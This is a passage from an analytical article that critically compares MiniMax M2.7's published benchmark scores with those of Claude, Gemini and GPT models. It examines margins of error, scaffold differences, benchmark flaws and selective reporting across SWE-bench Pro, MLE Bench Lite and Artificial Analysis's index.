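All six models in MiniMax's table scored between 54.2% and 57.7% on SWE-bench Pro. Even M2.5 was only 1.9 points behind Opus 4.6, so M2.7's closeness to Opus on this benchmark is not very informative. Scores varied more on MiniMax's other coding tests. An asterisk marks the company's internal benchmarks.

| Benchmark | M2.7 | Opus 4.6 | M2.7's lead over Opus | GPT-5.4 |
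|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SWE-bench | 52.7 | 50.3 | +2.4 | 49.0 |
| VIBE-Pro* | 55.6 | 55.6 | 0.0 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 56.2 | 57.3 | −1.1 | 57.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.5 | 77.8 | −1.3 | 70.5 |
| NL2Repo* | 39.8 | 43.7 | −3.9 | 46.8 |
| HyperTask* | 67.6 | 75.7 | −8.1 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 57.0 | 65.4 | −8.4 | 75.1 |

M2.7 did best at repairing existing software. It scored highest of the models MiniMax compared on Multi-SWE-bench and came within 1.3 points of Opus on SWE-bench Multilingual. Both benchmarks use several programming languages, and MiniMax ran them under the same conditions as SWE-bench Pro.

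M2.7's 2.4-point lead over Opus on Multi-SWE-bench is better evidence than their near-tie on SWE-bench Pro because Multi-SWE-bench is larger. Deng and colleagues give its size as 1,632 tasks. If MiniMax ran all of them, the lead is 39 tasks. That would exceed the margin of error as long as fewer than about 400 tasks were solved by only one of the two models, which is plausible. The lead doesn't show that M2.7 is better at programming in general, since the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 also beat Opus on this benchmark.

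On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, M2.7 scored 8.4 points below Opus and 18.1 below GPT-5.4. MiniMax used a corrected version of the tasks and gave M2.7 two hours for each. The rivals' scores that it took from official reports may come from the uncorrected version and from other settings. For example, Anthropic turned thinking off when it tested Opus 4.7 on this benchmark, while MiniMax left it on for M2.7. These differences make the exact gaps unreliable, but they probably don't explain an 18-point gap, and correcting faulty tasks would more likely have raised M2.7's score than lowered it.

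VIBE-Pro, NL2Repo and HyperTask are MiniMax's own tests, and outsiders cannot rerun them.

In VIBE-Pro, a model builds a complete application, such as a website, a phone app or a simulation. MiniMax installs the application and has Claude Code test it and judge how it works and looks. The score is an average of three trials. M2.7 tied with Opus at 55.6%. That score is far from reliable success and doesn't support MiniMax's conclusion at launch that users could hand such projects directly to M2.7. MiniMax had also trained M2.7 with rewards from an AI agent that tests finished applications, much as the benchmark's judge does.

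On NL2Repo, M2.7's large gain over M2.5 still left it 3.9 points behind Opus and 7.0 behind GPT-5.4.

M2.7 trailed Opus by 8.1 points on HyperTask, where each task has roughly 100 requirements and MiniMax scores the software against criteria that experts wrote. The launch article discusses the tie on VIBE-Pro but not this result, which appears in the technical report. The article alone therefore gives too favourable an impression of how M2.7 compares at building applications.

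M2.7 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 at repairing existing code but clearly behind on long command-line tasks and projects with many requirements. One likely reason is that MiniMax had plenty of training material for repairs, since GitHub has both the problems and the tests. Repair benchmarks may also be less sensitive to differences between strong models.

Opus 4.6 also did much better than M2.5 on Scale Labs' codebase questions, scoring 30.0 to M2.5's 10.3 in mini-swe-agent, although M2.5 had come close to Opus on SWE-bench Pro in MiniMax's table. A model can therefore nearly match Opus at fixing code and still be much worse at answering questions about it. Scale Labs' results don't include M2.7, which may have done better.

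### The missing SWE-bench Verified score

MiniMax published no SWE-bench Verified score for M2.7, even in the model card, which might look suspicious because the company had led its M2.5 announcement with that benchmark.

There was a good reason to drop SWE-bench Verified, however. On 23 February 2026, between the two releases, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It had examined 138 problems that one of its older models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Every leading model it tested could also reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2, for example, reproduced the exact code of a fix from a short hint.

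MiniMax doesn't say whether OpenAI's advice influenced it. Other companies kept using the benchmark, and Anthropic reported scores of about 95% on it in June. A score for M2.7 would have helped readers compare it with M2.5, but it would have been weak evidence of whether M2.7 was as good as Opus 4.6.

### SWE-bench Pro scores since March 2026

Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose quickly after M2.7's release. Opus 4.7, the direct successor to Opus 4.6, reached 64.3%, and Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model with a limited release, reached 77.8%. In June, R&D World (2026) cited Anthropic's documentation for scores of 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5, 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, less than a percentage point above GPT-5.4.

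The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes the 80.3% to Fable 5 instead. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that sometimes pass a task to the weaker Opus 4.8, which probably accounts for the difference.

OpenAI also gives 80.3% as the top score on the public tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. That is 587 tasks, 176 more than M2.7 solved. If all the tasks OpenAI considers broken were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 70%. A model scoring 80.3% must therefore pass at least a third of the broken tasks, whether because the tests are too lenient, it guesses what the tests require, or it has seen the solutions.

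As of December 2026, the 80.3% still appears to be the highest score from a leading laboratory, partly because the laboratories have moved on to other tests. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after the audit. The benchmark notes in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* cover newer tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 and do not mention SWE-bench Pro. Scale Labs still maintains its leaderboard, where the top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, scores 61.5%.

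Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid the same flaws. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for it, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but the difference was again not statistically significant.

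## Where M2.7 beat, matched and trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro

M2.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out even in MiniMax's full results table. Of the 19 benchmarks with scores for both models, M2.7 won nine, lost nine and tied one. But six of M2.7's wins were on MiniMax's own tests, while all nine of Gemini's were on public benchmarks. Some accounts of the launch said M2.7 had surpassed Gemini, usually because it scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Pro to Gemini's 54.2%.

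### The 19 benchmarks

M2.7's wins come first in this list from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, followed by the tie and the losses. An asterisk marks MiniMax's in-house benchmarks.

| Benchmark | M2.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | M2.7's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Modeling Pro* | 57.0 | 35.6 | +21.4 |
| MEWC v2* | 63.3 | 42.2 | +21.1 |
| HyperTask* | 67.6 | 50.9 | +16.7 |
| VIBE-Pro* | 55.6 | 41.0 | +14.6 |
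| GDPval-AA | 50.0 | 41.0 | +9.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 94.2 | 88.7 | +5.5 |
| NL2Repo* | 39.8 | 35.9 | +3.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 56.2 | 54.2 | +2.0 |
| MM Claw* | 62.7 | 61.8 | +0.9 |
| MLE Bench Lite | 66.6 | 66.6 | 0.0 |
| AA-LCR | 72.0 | 72.7 | −0.7 |
| IFBench | 76.0 | 77.1 | −1.1 |
| Toolathlon | 46.3 | 48.8 | −2.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 89.8 | 94.1 | −4.3 |
| BrowseComp | 77.8 | 85.9 | −8.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.8 | 91.2 | −9.4 |
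| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 57.0 | 68.5 | −11.5 |
| SciCode | 47.0 | 58.9 | −11.9 |
| HLE | 28.0 | 44.7 | −16.7 |

MiniMax's launch chart, which The Decoder reproduced, was more flattering to M2.7. It showed seven benchmarks and the Artificial Analysis index. The technical report gives Gemini scores for six of those seven benchmarks. M2.7 beat Gemini on four, tied on one and trailed only on Toolathlon. The chart left out M2.7's four largest losses, so a reader who saw only the chart could reasonably have concluded that M2.7 was the better model.

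As a rough average, M2.7 led by 13.1 points on the six in-house tests and trailed by 3.8 on the thirteen public ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 beat M2.7 on four of the same six tests and tied it on a fifth, which makes it less likely that MiniMax wrote tests that suit its own models. On all six, Gemini scored below every other American model that MiniMax tested, and on three it scored below even M2.5. Either Gemini is weak at this kind of work or MiniMax's setup suited it badly.

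Of M2.7's nine wins over Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one in office work is the best supported, because evidence from outside MiniMax also shows that Gemini is weak there. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the company's summary of the model and its test results, gives Gemini a GDPval-AA rating of 1317, well below Opus 4.6 at 1606 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1633. M2.7's rating at launch was 1495. By the Elo formula, M2.7's 178-point lead means it should win about 74% of comparisons with Gemini. (Subtracting 500 from a rating and dividing by 20 gives the scores in MiniMax's table.) Google's figures date from February and M2.7's from March, but the scale had probably not moved, since Artificial Analysis (2026) still had Opus 4.6 at 1606 in March.

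Gemini 3.1 Pro's clearest advantage was in knowledge and science, where it led M2.7 by 16.7 points on HLE and 9.4 on MMLU-Pro. Larger models tend to do better on such tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably much larger than M2.7.

### The two-point lead on SWE-bench Pro

M2.7 solved about 15 more of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, 411 against 396. This lead, like the gap to Opus 4.6, is probably within the margin of error. It would exceed the margin only if the two models got different results on fewer than about 60 tasks.

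The two scores also come from different setups. Google published the same 54.2% for Gemini a month before M2.7's release and said it came from a single attempt at each task. MiniMax averaged four trials of M2.7 in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 46.1% when Scale Labs ran it in mini-swe-agent. Scale Labs has not tested M2.7, whose score might have dropped just as much in that setup.

Changing the scaffold can also raise one model's score while lowering another's. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a simple command-line scaffold called Terminus-2. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Opus scored 56.7%, 3.3 points above Anthropic's own figure, while GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, 7.2 points below OpenAI's. With shifts of that size, a two-point lead between models tested in different setups is very weak evidence of which one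 repairs software better.

### Google's scores for Gemini and MiniMax's

MiniMax did not understate Gemini's results where Google had published its own. Seven benchmarks appear in both companies' tables:

| Benchmark | Google's score for Gemini | MiniMax's score for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| BrowseComp | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| GDPval-AA | 1317 (about 41) | 41.0 |
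| SciCode | 59 | 58.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 94.3 | 94.1 |
| HLE | 44.4 | 44.7 |

The exact matches suggest that MiniMax copied some of these scores, as it says it did for some models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The technical report describes a single scaffold for BrowseComp, WebExplorer, and says elsewhere that all models share the same scaffold on agentic tests. But MiniMax's BrowseComp scores for Gemini, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are identical to those in Google's table, and three separate reruns would be very unlikely to match to the decimal. M2.7 therefore probably used WebExplorer while the other models used whatever search tools their own companies chose, so its real gap on BrowseComp could be larger or smaller than the reported 8.1 points.

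M2.7's scores are less consistent. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the same results as MiniMax, to the nearest point, on SciCode, IFBench and HLE. But it measured 87% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with MiniMax's 89.8%, and 69% on AA-LCR, compared with MiniMax's 72.0%. With those lower scores, M2.7 would trail Gemini by about 7 points instead of 4.3 on GPQA-Diamond, and by nearly 4 points instead of less than one on AA-LCR.

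MiniMax reported that M2.7 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 94.2% to 88.7% on AIME 2026, an American competition mathematics exam. Google's table has no result for it. The exam has 30 problems a year, so M2.7's lead is less than two problems. MiniMax's score for Gemini also looks low. *AIME*, by the independent tester Vals AI, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first in April with 98.13%. Vals AI may have used another year's problems, so this doesn't prove that MiniMax's figure is wrong, but I would not give the win much weight.

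### How a model earns a medal

MiniMax used MLE Bench Lite, on which M2.7 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro, to support its claim that M2.7 can improve its own work. The full benchmark, MLE-bench, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a set of data. The Lite version contains the 22 competitions for which Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (*MLE-bench*, 2024) estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting the time to train the model.

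The tasks include spotting cacti in aerial photographs, predicting taxi fares in New York and detecting whale calls in recordings. The language model has to write code that trains a separate, smaller model, and then submit that model's predictions. It may not fill in the predictions from its own knowledge. M2.7 could therefore enter the ten competitions that involve pictures, even though it cannot read images.

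A grading program scores the submission and finds where it would have placed among the human teams that took part. Medals follow Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams. With fewer than 100 teams, the top 40% earn at least bronze and the top 10% earn gold. With 1,000 or more, the top 10% earn at least bronze, and gold goes to roughly the top ten teams plus one more for every 500 teams. The medal rate counts a bronze the same as a gold.

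A medal is a high standard, but a model that earns one wouldn't necessarily beat today's competitors. Some of the competitions date from 2013, and a model can use techniques that the original entrants didn't have. Kaggle also rarely releases its test data, so Chan and colleagues usually had to make a new test set from part of the training data. They expect scores on the new test sets to be comparable with the human scores, especially on average.

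### M2.7's three runs

MiniMax gave M2.7 one A30 graphics processor and 24 hours for each competition, and repeated the whole set three times. M2.7 worked in a simple scaffold with three parts:

- Short-term memory: after each round, M2.7 wrote a file recording what it had done.
- Self-criticism: it reviewed the round's results and suggested what to try next.
- Self-optimization: it used the notes and criticism from all earlier rounds to improve its solution.

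At the end, MiniMax chose the version that had done best on validation data, which is held back from training, and graded it on the test set. This way of choosing is sound because it doesn't use the test answers.

The medal rate rose over the 24 hours, and MiniMax calls the result "the most direct evidence for the self-evolution capability". But M2.7 was improving its competition entries, and its parameters didn't change. More time also helps models in other scaffolds. Chan and colleagues found that the medal rate of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rose from 8.7% to 11.8% on the full benchmark when they gave it 100 hours instead of 24. MiniMax published no run without the memory and self-criticism, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

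M2.7's best run won 9 gold medals, 5 silver and 1 bronze, which is 15 medals in 22 competitions, or 68.2%. Its average over the three runs was 66.6%. Like the scores of M2.7 and M2.5, the four rivals' scores correspond to whole numbers of medals out of 66 attempts:

| Model | Medal rate | Medals in 66 attempts | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 50 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 48 | 16.0 |
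| GPT-5.4 | 71.2% | 47 | 15.7 |
| M2.7 | 66.6% | 44 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.6% | 44 | 14.7 |
| M2.5 | 51.5% | 34 | 11.3 |

(44 out of 66 is 66.67% and 50 out of 66 is 75.76%, so MiniMax seems to have cut off the extra digits instead of rounding.)

M2.7 won six fewer medals than Opus, or two fewer per run, and three fewer than GPT-5.4, or one fewer per run. MiniMax wrote at launch that M2.7 was second only to those two models. In the technical report, Sonnet 4.6 also scored higher than M2.7, which puts M2.7 in a tie with Gemini for fourth place. MiniMax may not have tested Sonnet before the launch.

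### What 66 attempts can show

The 66 attempts come from repeated runs on the same 22 competitions, so the repeats add little information, as on SWE-bench Pro. The 95% margin of error on M2.7's medal rate would be about 11 points if all 66 attempts were independent. In the extreme case, where every run gives the same results, there are only 22 independent observations and the margin is about 20 points.

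M2.7 seems to have been close to that extreme. It won 44 medals over three runs, including 15 in its best run, which leaves 29 for the other two. If "best" means the most medals, it can't have won more than 15 in either of the others, so it must have won 15 in one and 14 in the other. Such steady results suggest that M2.7 reliably won medals in some competitions and reliably missed them in others, although three runs are too few to be sure.

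Opus, which finished six medals ahead, was probably better than M2.7 on these 22 competitions. M2.7 won 15, 15 and 14 medals in its three runs, which gives its average a standard error (how much the average would vary if MiniMax repeated the test) of about 1.5 points. If Opus varied equally little, the standard error on the gap between them would be 2.1 points, far less than the 9.1-point gap itself. GPT-5.4's lead of 4.5 points is less certain.

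It is much harder to say whether Opus would also win on 22 new competitions, because two competitions in which Opus always won a medal and M2.7 never did could account for the whole six-medal gap.

The tie with Gemini is just as imprecise. If each model always won a medal in three competitions where the other never did, and their results were the same in the remaining 16, they would tie. The margin of error on the difference would still be 1.96 × √6, or 4.8 competitions (about 22 percentage points). Either model could therefore be considerably better at machine-learning work in general, despite their equal scores on this benchmark.

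Several of the 22 competitions also have known faults. OpenAI, which maintains the benchmark, says one competition, about requests for free pizza, should be dropped because a data field reveals the answer. In three others, the best human scores are barely higher than the median, so a tiny change in accuracy could decide whether a model gets a medal.

### Whether the rivals used the same scaffold

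MiniMax probably ran all the models on MLE Bench Lite in the same scaffold. The technical report says that models share one on agentic tests, and its description of MLE Bench Lite mentions no exceptions. The BrowseComp scores show that this statement isn't fully reliable, but the medal counts on MLE Bench Lite support it. Every rival's score fits 66 attempts, the number expected if MiniMax gave each model three runs. Google's published results for Gemini don't include MLE Bench Lite, so MiniMax couldn't have copied a score from them.

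The scaffold may not have suited all the models equally. According to the technical report, the scaffold contains no human-written code, so a MiniMax model presumably wrote it. MiniMax doesn't say whether it adjusted the scaffold while testing M2.7 or whether it made any changes for the other models.

Scores on this benchmark can depend heavily on the scaffold. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all 75 competitions, and it won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds.

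Gemini 3.1 Pro might well have won more medals in a different scaffold from MiniMax's. OpenAI's leaderboard for the benchmark includes several systems built mainly on the older Gemini 3 Pro, and they won medals in 68 to 80% of Lite attempts. One of them, MLEvolve, lists no other model and reached 80.3% in 12 hours, or 53 medals in 66 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro won nine fewer in MiniMax's 24-hour runs, for a rate of 66.6%. The leaderboard systems were designed for machine-learning competitions, and M2.7 might do better in them too.

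MiniMax also gave the models a web search tool. The benchmark's rules forbid looking up solutions, many of which are on Kaggle and GitHub. Chan and colleagues provide a program that compares submitted code with popular public solutions, but MiniMax doesn't say whether it ran this program or blocked those sites. If all the models could search, the comparison between them may still be fair, but the comparison with human competitors would unfairly favor the models.

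### Abilities that MiniMax's tests leave out

Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts images, audio and video, while M2.7 accepts only text. None of the 19 shared results reflects this difference much. Google reports that Gemini scored 80.5% on MMMU-Pro, which tests questions about images such as charts and diagrams and so can't be run on M2.7. For someone who needs a model to read scanned invoices or check how a web page looks, this difference matters more than any result in MiniMax's table.

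Gemini can also take in up to a million tokens at once, about five times the 192,000 that MiniMax gives for the M2 series. The practical advantage is smaller because Gemini is less reliable at that length. On MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find particular passages in a long text, it scored 84.9% at 128,000 tokens but only 26.3% at a million.

MiniMax left out some tests in Google's table that M2.7 could have taken. Gemini scored 77.1% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, 92.6% on MMMLU, a knowledge test in many languages, and 69.2% on MCP Atlas, which tests work with several software tools. Without scores for M2.7, it is unclear whether it would have trailed Gemini on these tests, or by how much. MiniMax's selection did not always favour its own model. Its table also omits a test on which Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 34% for M2.7 and 50% for Gemini.

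MiniMax added image and video input in M3, M2.7's successor, and extended the context window to a million tokens. In its announcement, MiniMax called these abilities and strong coding "table stakes for closed-source frontier models". M3 scored about 80% on MMMU-Pro in Artificial Analysis's tests, roughly what Google had reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

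## The Artificial Analysis index and the disputed placing

M2.7 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 8 points above M2.5 and level with GLM-5. VentureBeat reported on launch day that this put it eighth overall. Another account puts M2.7 fifth, behind variants of Claude Opus 4.6. The fifth place does not fit the main index, and the table it comes from is unclear. M2.7's best result from Artificial Analysis was in office work, where only GPT-5.4 and two Claude models rated higher.

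### How the index was built

From January to June 2026, Artificial Analysis used version 4.0 of the index, which combined ten benchmarks in four categories worth 25% each. The firm ran all the tests itself. It gives every model the same prompts, without worked examples, and normally counts only the first attempt at each question, though on some tests it averages the results of several runs. It uses the same scaffold for all models on tasks with tools.

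That makes the index a cleaner comparison than MiniMax's own table.

The scores and changes below are Artificial Analysis's own measurements. The grouping follows the weights it published for the next version of the index.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | M2.7 | Change from M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce office documents | 1494 (Elo) | +291 |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Fix customers' phone problems in conversation | 84.8% | −11 |
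| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete hard tasks at a command line | – | +5 |
| Coding | SciCode | Write scientific code | 47% | +4 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions or decline to | +1 | +41 |
| General | AA-LCR | Answer questions about long documents | 69% | +3 |
| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 76% | +4 |
| Science | HLE | Answer very hard expert questions | 28% | +9 |
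| Science | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 87% | +3 |
| Science | CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 1% | – |

The 84.8% comes from Design for Online's *MiniMax* (2026), a listing that copies Artificial Analysis's data. The listing also gives M2.7's index score to one decimal place, 49.6.

τ²-Bench is the only one of these tests on which Artificial Analysis reported a fall. The model plays a support agent for a phone company, and a second language model plays the customer. The model passes if the customer's problem is fixed at the end, for instance if mobile data works again, however pleasant the conversation was. There are 114 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each three times. M2.7 therefore failed about 52 of 342 conversations, compared with roughly 14 for M2.5.

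An 11-point fall equals 12 or 13 tasks. If the two models had different results on as many as 25 tasks, the margin of error would be about 10 tasks, so the fall is probably real. Artificial Analysis did not explain it. Anyone planning to use M2.7 for customer support should test it against M2.5 first.

The 5-point gain on Terminal-Bench Hard is weaker evidence because Artificial Analysis used 44 tasks. The gain is about two tasks and could easily be due to chance.

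### Where the eight points came from

Artificial Analysis said the index score rose from 42 to 50 because the model did better at office work and produced fewer hallucinations, which are confident wrong answers. The drop in hallucinations seems to have contributed more.

On the converted scale that MiniMax's table also uses, where 20 rating points count as one, M2.7's 291-point gain on GDPval-AA becomes 14.6 points. GDPval-AA also appears to count twice as much as τ²-Bench within the agents category. M2.5 had a converted GDPval-AA score of 35.75 at its launch and about 95.8% on τ²-Bench:

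(2 × 35.75 + 95.8) / 3 = 55.8

Artificial Analysis gave M2.5 a score of 56 on its sub-index for agentic work, the Agentic Index. With equal weights, the score would have been 66.

M2.7's Agentic Index was 62.1, about 6 points higher. A lower τ²-Bench score cancelled more than a third of the gain from office work. Because agentic tasks make up a quarter of the overall index, those 6 points added only about 1.5 to the overall score.

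Scores on the two coding tests rose by 4 and 5 points, which adds just over 1 point to the index whatever the tests' relative weights. In science, HLE rose by 9 points and GPQA Diamond by 3, while the CritPt score, at 1%, can hardly have changed much. Under the relative weights that Artificial Analysis used from June, the science tests add about 1.3 points.

That leaves around 4 of the 8 points for the general category. IFBench and AA-LCR rose by 4 and 3 points, which accounts for less than 1 of those 4 points. The other 3 or more must come from AA-Omniscience, where M2.7 improved by guessing less. This is an estimate, but even if HLE made up the whole science category, the general category would still have contributed about 3 points.

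M2.7 therefore gained about 8 points on the index, but its performance on tasks did not improve by 8 points. A buyer who wants a model for coding or office work should look at the results for those tasks separately.

### What the hallucination rate measures

On AA-Omniscience, a model can answer a factual question or decline to. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

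hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

A rate of 34% means that, of the questions M2.7 failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about a third and declined to answer most of the others. It is not the share of all M2.7's answers that were wrong.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an AA-Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. M2.5 answered 25% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 75%. That is 66% of all questions, and 25 − 66 gives its published index of −41. M2.7's results can be calculated from the same two formulas.

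| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 25 | 66 | 9 | 88% | −41 |
| M2.7 | 26 | 25 | 49 | 34% | +1 |

(Artificial Analysis later gave M2.5's index as −40 and its hallucination rate as 89%.)

M2.7 answered hardly any more questions correctly than M2.5. It declined about half the questions, almost all of which M2.5 would have got wrong. This is an improvement for most users, since a wrong answer is more likely to do damage than a refusal. But M2.7 still gave about as many wrong answers as right ones.

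Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 46%, both higher than M2.7's, but neither model necessarily gave more wrong answers. The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and a model that knows more has fewer of those. With a 50% rate, Gemini would need to answer just over half the questions correctly to give fewer wrong answers than M2.7. Gemini's large leads on HLE and MMLU-Pro suggest that it knows considerably more.

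The test also gives little information about mistakes in agentic work. A model may answer "I don't know" when asked for a date and still report that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't.

### The cost of running the index

Artificial Analysis spent $176 to run M2.7 through the ten benchmarks, less than a third of the $547 it spent on GLM-5, which got the same score.

| Model | Index score | Output tokens (millions) | Cost of the run |
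|---|---|---|---|
| M2.7 | 50 | 87 | $176 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | 110 | $547 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 49 | 77 | $348 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 89 | $371 |
| M2.5 | 42 | 56 | $125 |

MiMo-V2-Pro is from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI.

Most of M2.7's cost advantage comes from its lower price per token. GLM-5 generated only 26% more tokens but cost more than three times as much. M2.7's 87 million output tokens cost about $104 at $1.20 per million. The remaining $72 would pay for about 240 million input tokens at $0.30 per million, many of them probably from earlier steps that the model has to process again in agentic tasks.

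M2.7 wrote 55% more tokens than M2.5 on the index and cost 41% more to run. Artificial Analysis listed the same input and output prices for both models. If M2.5's input price was half that of M2.7, as MiniMax had announced, the cost increase for users would have been larger.

These figures are the total cost of running one mix of tests. They don't include failed attempts that a user has to repeat, or the time spent checking the work. M2.7 could also lose some of its price advantage on jobs where it needs many more steps than a stronger model.

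### How GDPval-AA works

GDPval-AA uses the 220 public tasks of GDPval, which OpenAI wrote with professionals from 44 occupations in nine industries. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* describes the test, which works as follows:

1. The model gets a work assignment, such as preparing a presentation or an analysis.
2. It works in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's own scaffold, where it can run commands and browse the web. In March 2026 it had up to 100 turns.
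3. It hands in files, which can be documents, slides, diagrams or spreadsheets.
4. A judge compares two models' work on the same task without knowing which model produced which, and picks the better one.
5. Artificial Analysis turns the results of many such comparisons into Elo ratings.

The judge was another language model, which under version 4.0 was first Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and later Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Language models may rate work that resembles their own more highly, but the leaderboard shows no obvious sign of that, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 19th and Gemini 3 Pro was 32nd. Artificial Analysis still replaced the single judge with a panel of three in June.

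In March, the rating scale was fixed by setting GPT-5.1 without reasoning at 1000, with no margin of error. M2.7's rating of almost 1500 therefore shows how it compared with other models, but not whether its work was good enough for a client or how it compared with a professional's.

Artificial Analysis tested M2.7 independently of MiniMax, but MiniMax had based training tasks on a subset of GDPval. If that subset came from the 220 public tasks, M2.7 was trained on tasks very similar to those in the test.

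### The ratings on 18 March

These were the ten highest entries on the GDPval-AA leaderboard on the day of M2.7's release. The last column gives M2.7's expected win rate against each, calculated with the Elo formula.

| Place | Entry | Rating | Margin | M2.7's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 1667 | −37/+41 | 27% |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max effort) | 1633 | −42/+39 | 31% |
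| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 1606 | −36/+42 | 34% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 (no reasoning, high effort) | 1579 | −44/+50 | 38% |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (no reasoning, high effort) | 1553 | −38/+35 | 41% |
| 6 | MiniMax M2.7 | 1491 | −32/+34 | – |
| 7 | GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh) | 1462 | −32/+33 | 54% |
| 8 | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 1462 | −32/+36 | 54% |
| 9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (no reasoning, low effort) | 1449 | −30/+32 | 56% |
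| 10 | MiMo-V2-Pro | 1429 | −31/+33 | 59% |

M2.7's rating was 1491 in this table, 1494 in Artificial Analysis's later article and 1495 in MiniMax's announcement. The differences are far smaller than the margin of error.

M2.7 should therefore lose about two out of three comparisons with Opus 4.6 and almost three out of four with GPT-5.4. Its expected win rate against M2.5 is 84%, as calculated earlier, which is slightly below the 88% that MiniMax announced.

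Given the margins of error, and if the errors in the two ratings are independent, M2.7's expected win rate could be from about 28% to 41% against Opus and from about 80% to 87% against M2.5. M2.7's margin of error overlaps with those of the entries in fifth and seventh to tenth place. It was clearly behind the top four and clearly ahead of M2.5, but its exact place among its neighbours was partly due to chance.

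MiniMax wrote that M2.7 was behind only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 "among 45 models". This placing is correct if each model counts once. The full leaderboard had 293 entries that day, including variants and a few consumer chatbots, so MiniMax must have counted only some of them.

In Artificial Analysis's article, M2.7 was also 88 points ahead of GLM-5 on office work, which means it should win about 62% of comparisons between the two. They had the same score on the main index, so GLM-5 must have scored higher on other tests.

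### Why MiniMax's chart shows 50

MiniMax's launch chart gives M2.7 a score of 50 on GDPval-AA instead of 1495 because it uses the converted scale. A label in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. MiniMax-M3* writes the conversion as a fraction between 0 and 1:

(1495 − 500) / 2000 = 0.4975

This rounds to 50%. By coincidence, M2.7 also scores 50 on the whole index, so the chart has two bars with the same number.

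The converted score makes gaps between models look smaller. GPT-5.4's rating converts to 58, only 8 points above M2.7's, although GPT-5.4 has a large advantage in direct comparisons. The converted score is also not a pass rate or a win rate.

### Fifth or eighth

VentureBeat gave M2.7's score of 50 and its eighth place together, next to a chart from Artificial Analysis. Its figure therefore refers to the main index on 18 March. (M2.7 was also eighth in LMArena's coding category, which is a separate result.)

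The fifth place supposedly comes from a table that lists variants of Opus 4.6 separately. But a full table of the main index with separate variants could not have had M2.7 in fifth place, unless Artificial Analysis had changed some scores. VentureBeat does not say whether the seven entries ahead of M2.7 were all different models. If they included variants, M2.7 was eighth in a count with variants. If they were seven different models, adding their variants could only push M2.7 further down. New releases over the following week could also only have lowered its place.

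There are three more likely explanations, none of them certain.

- The account may refer to GDPval-AA. Two variants of Opus 4.6 were directly relevant there, in third and fourth place. M2.7 was sixth with all variants and fourth without them. It would have been fifth in a chart that showed both Opus variants but only one of Sonnet 4.6.
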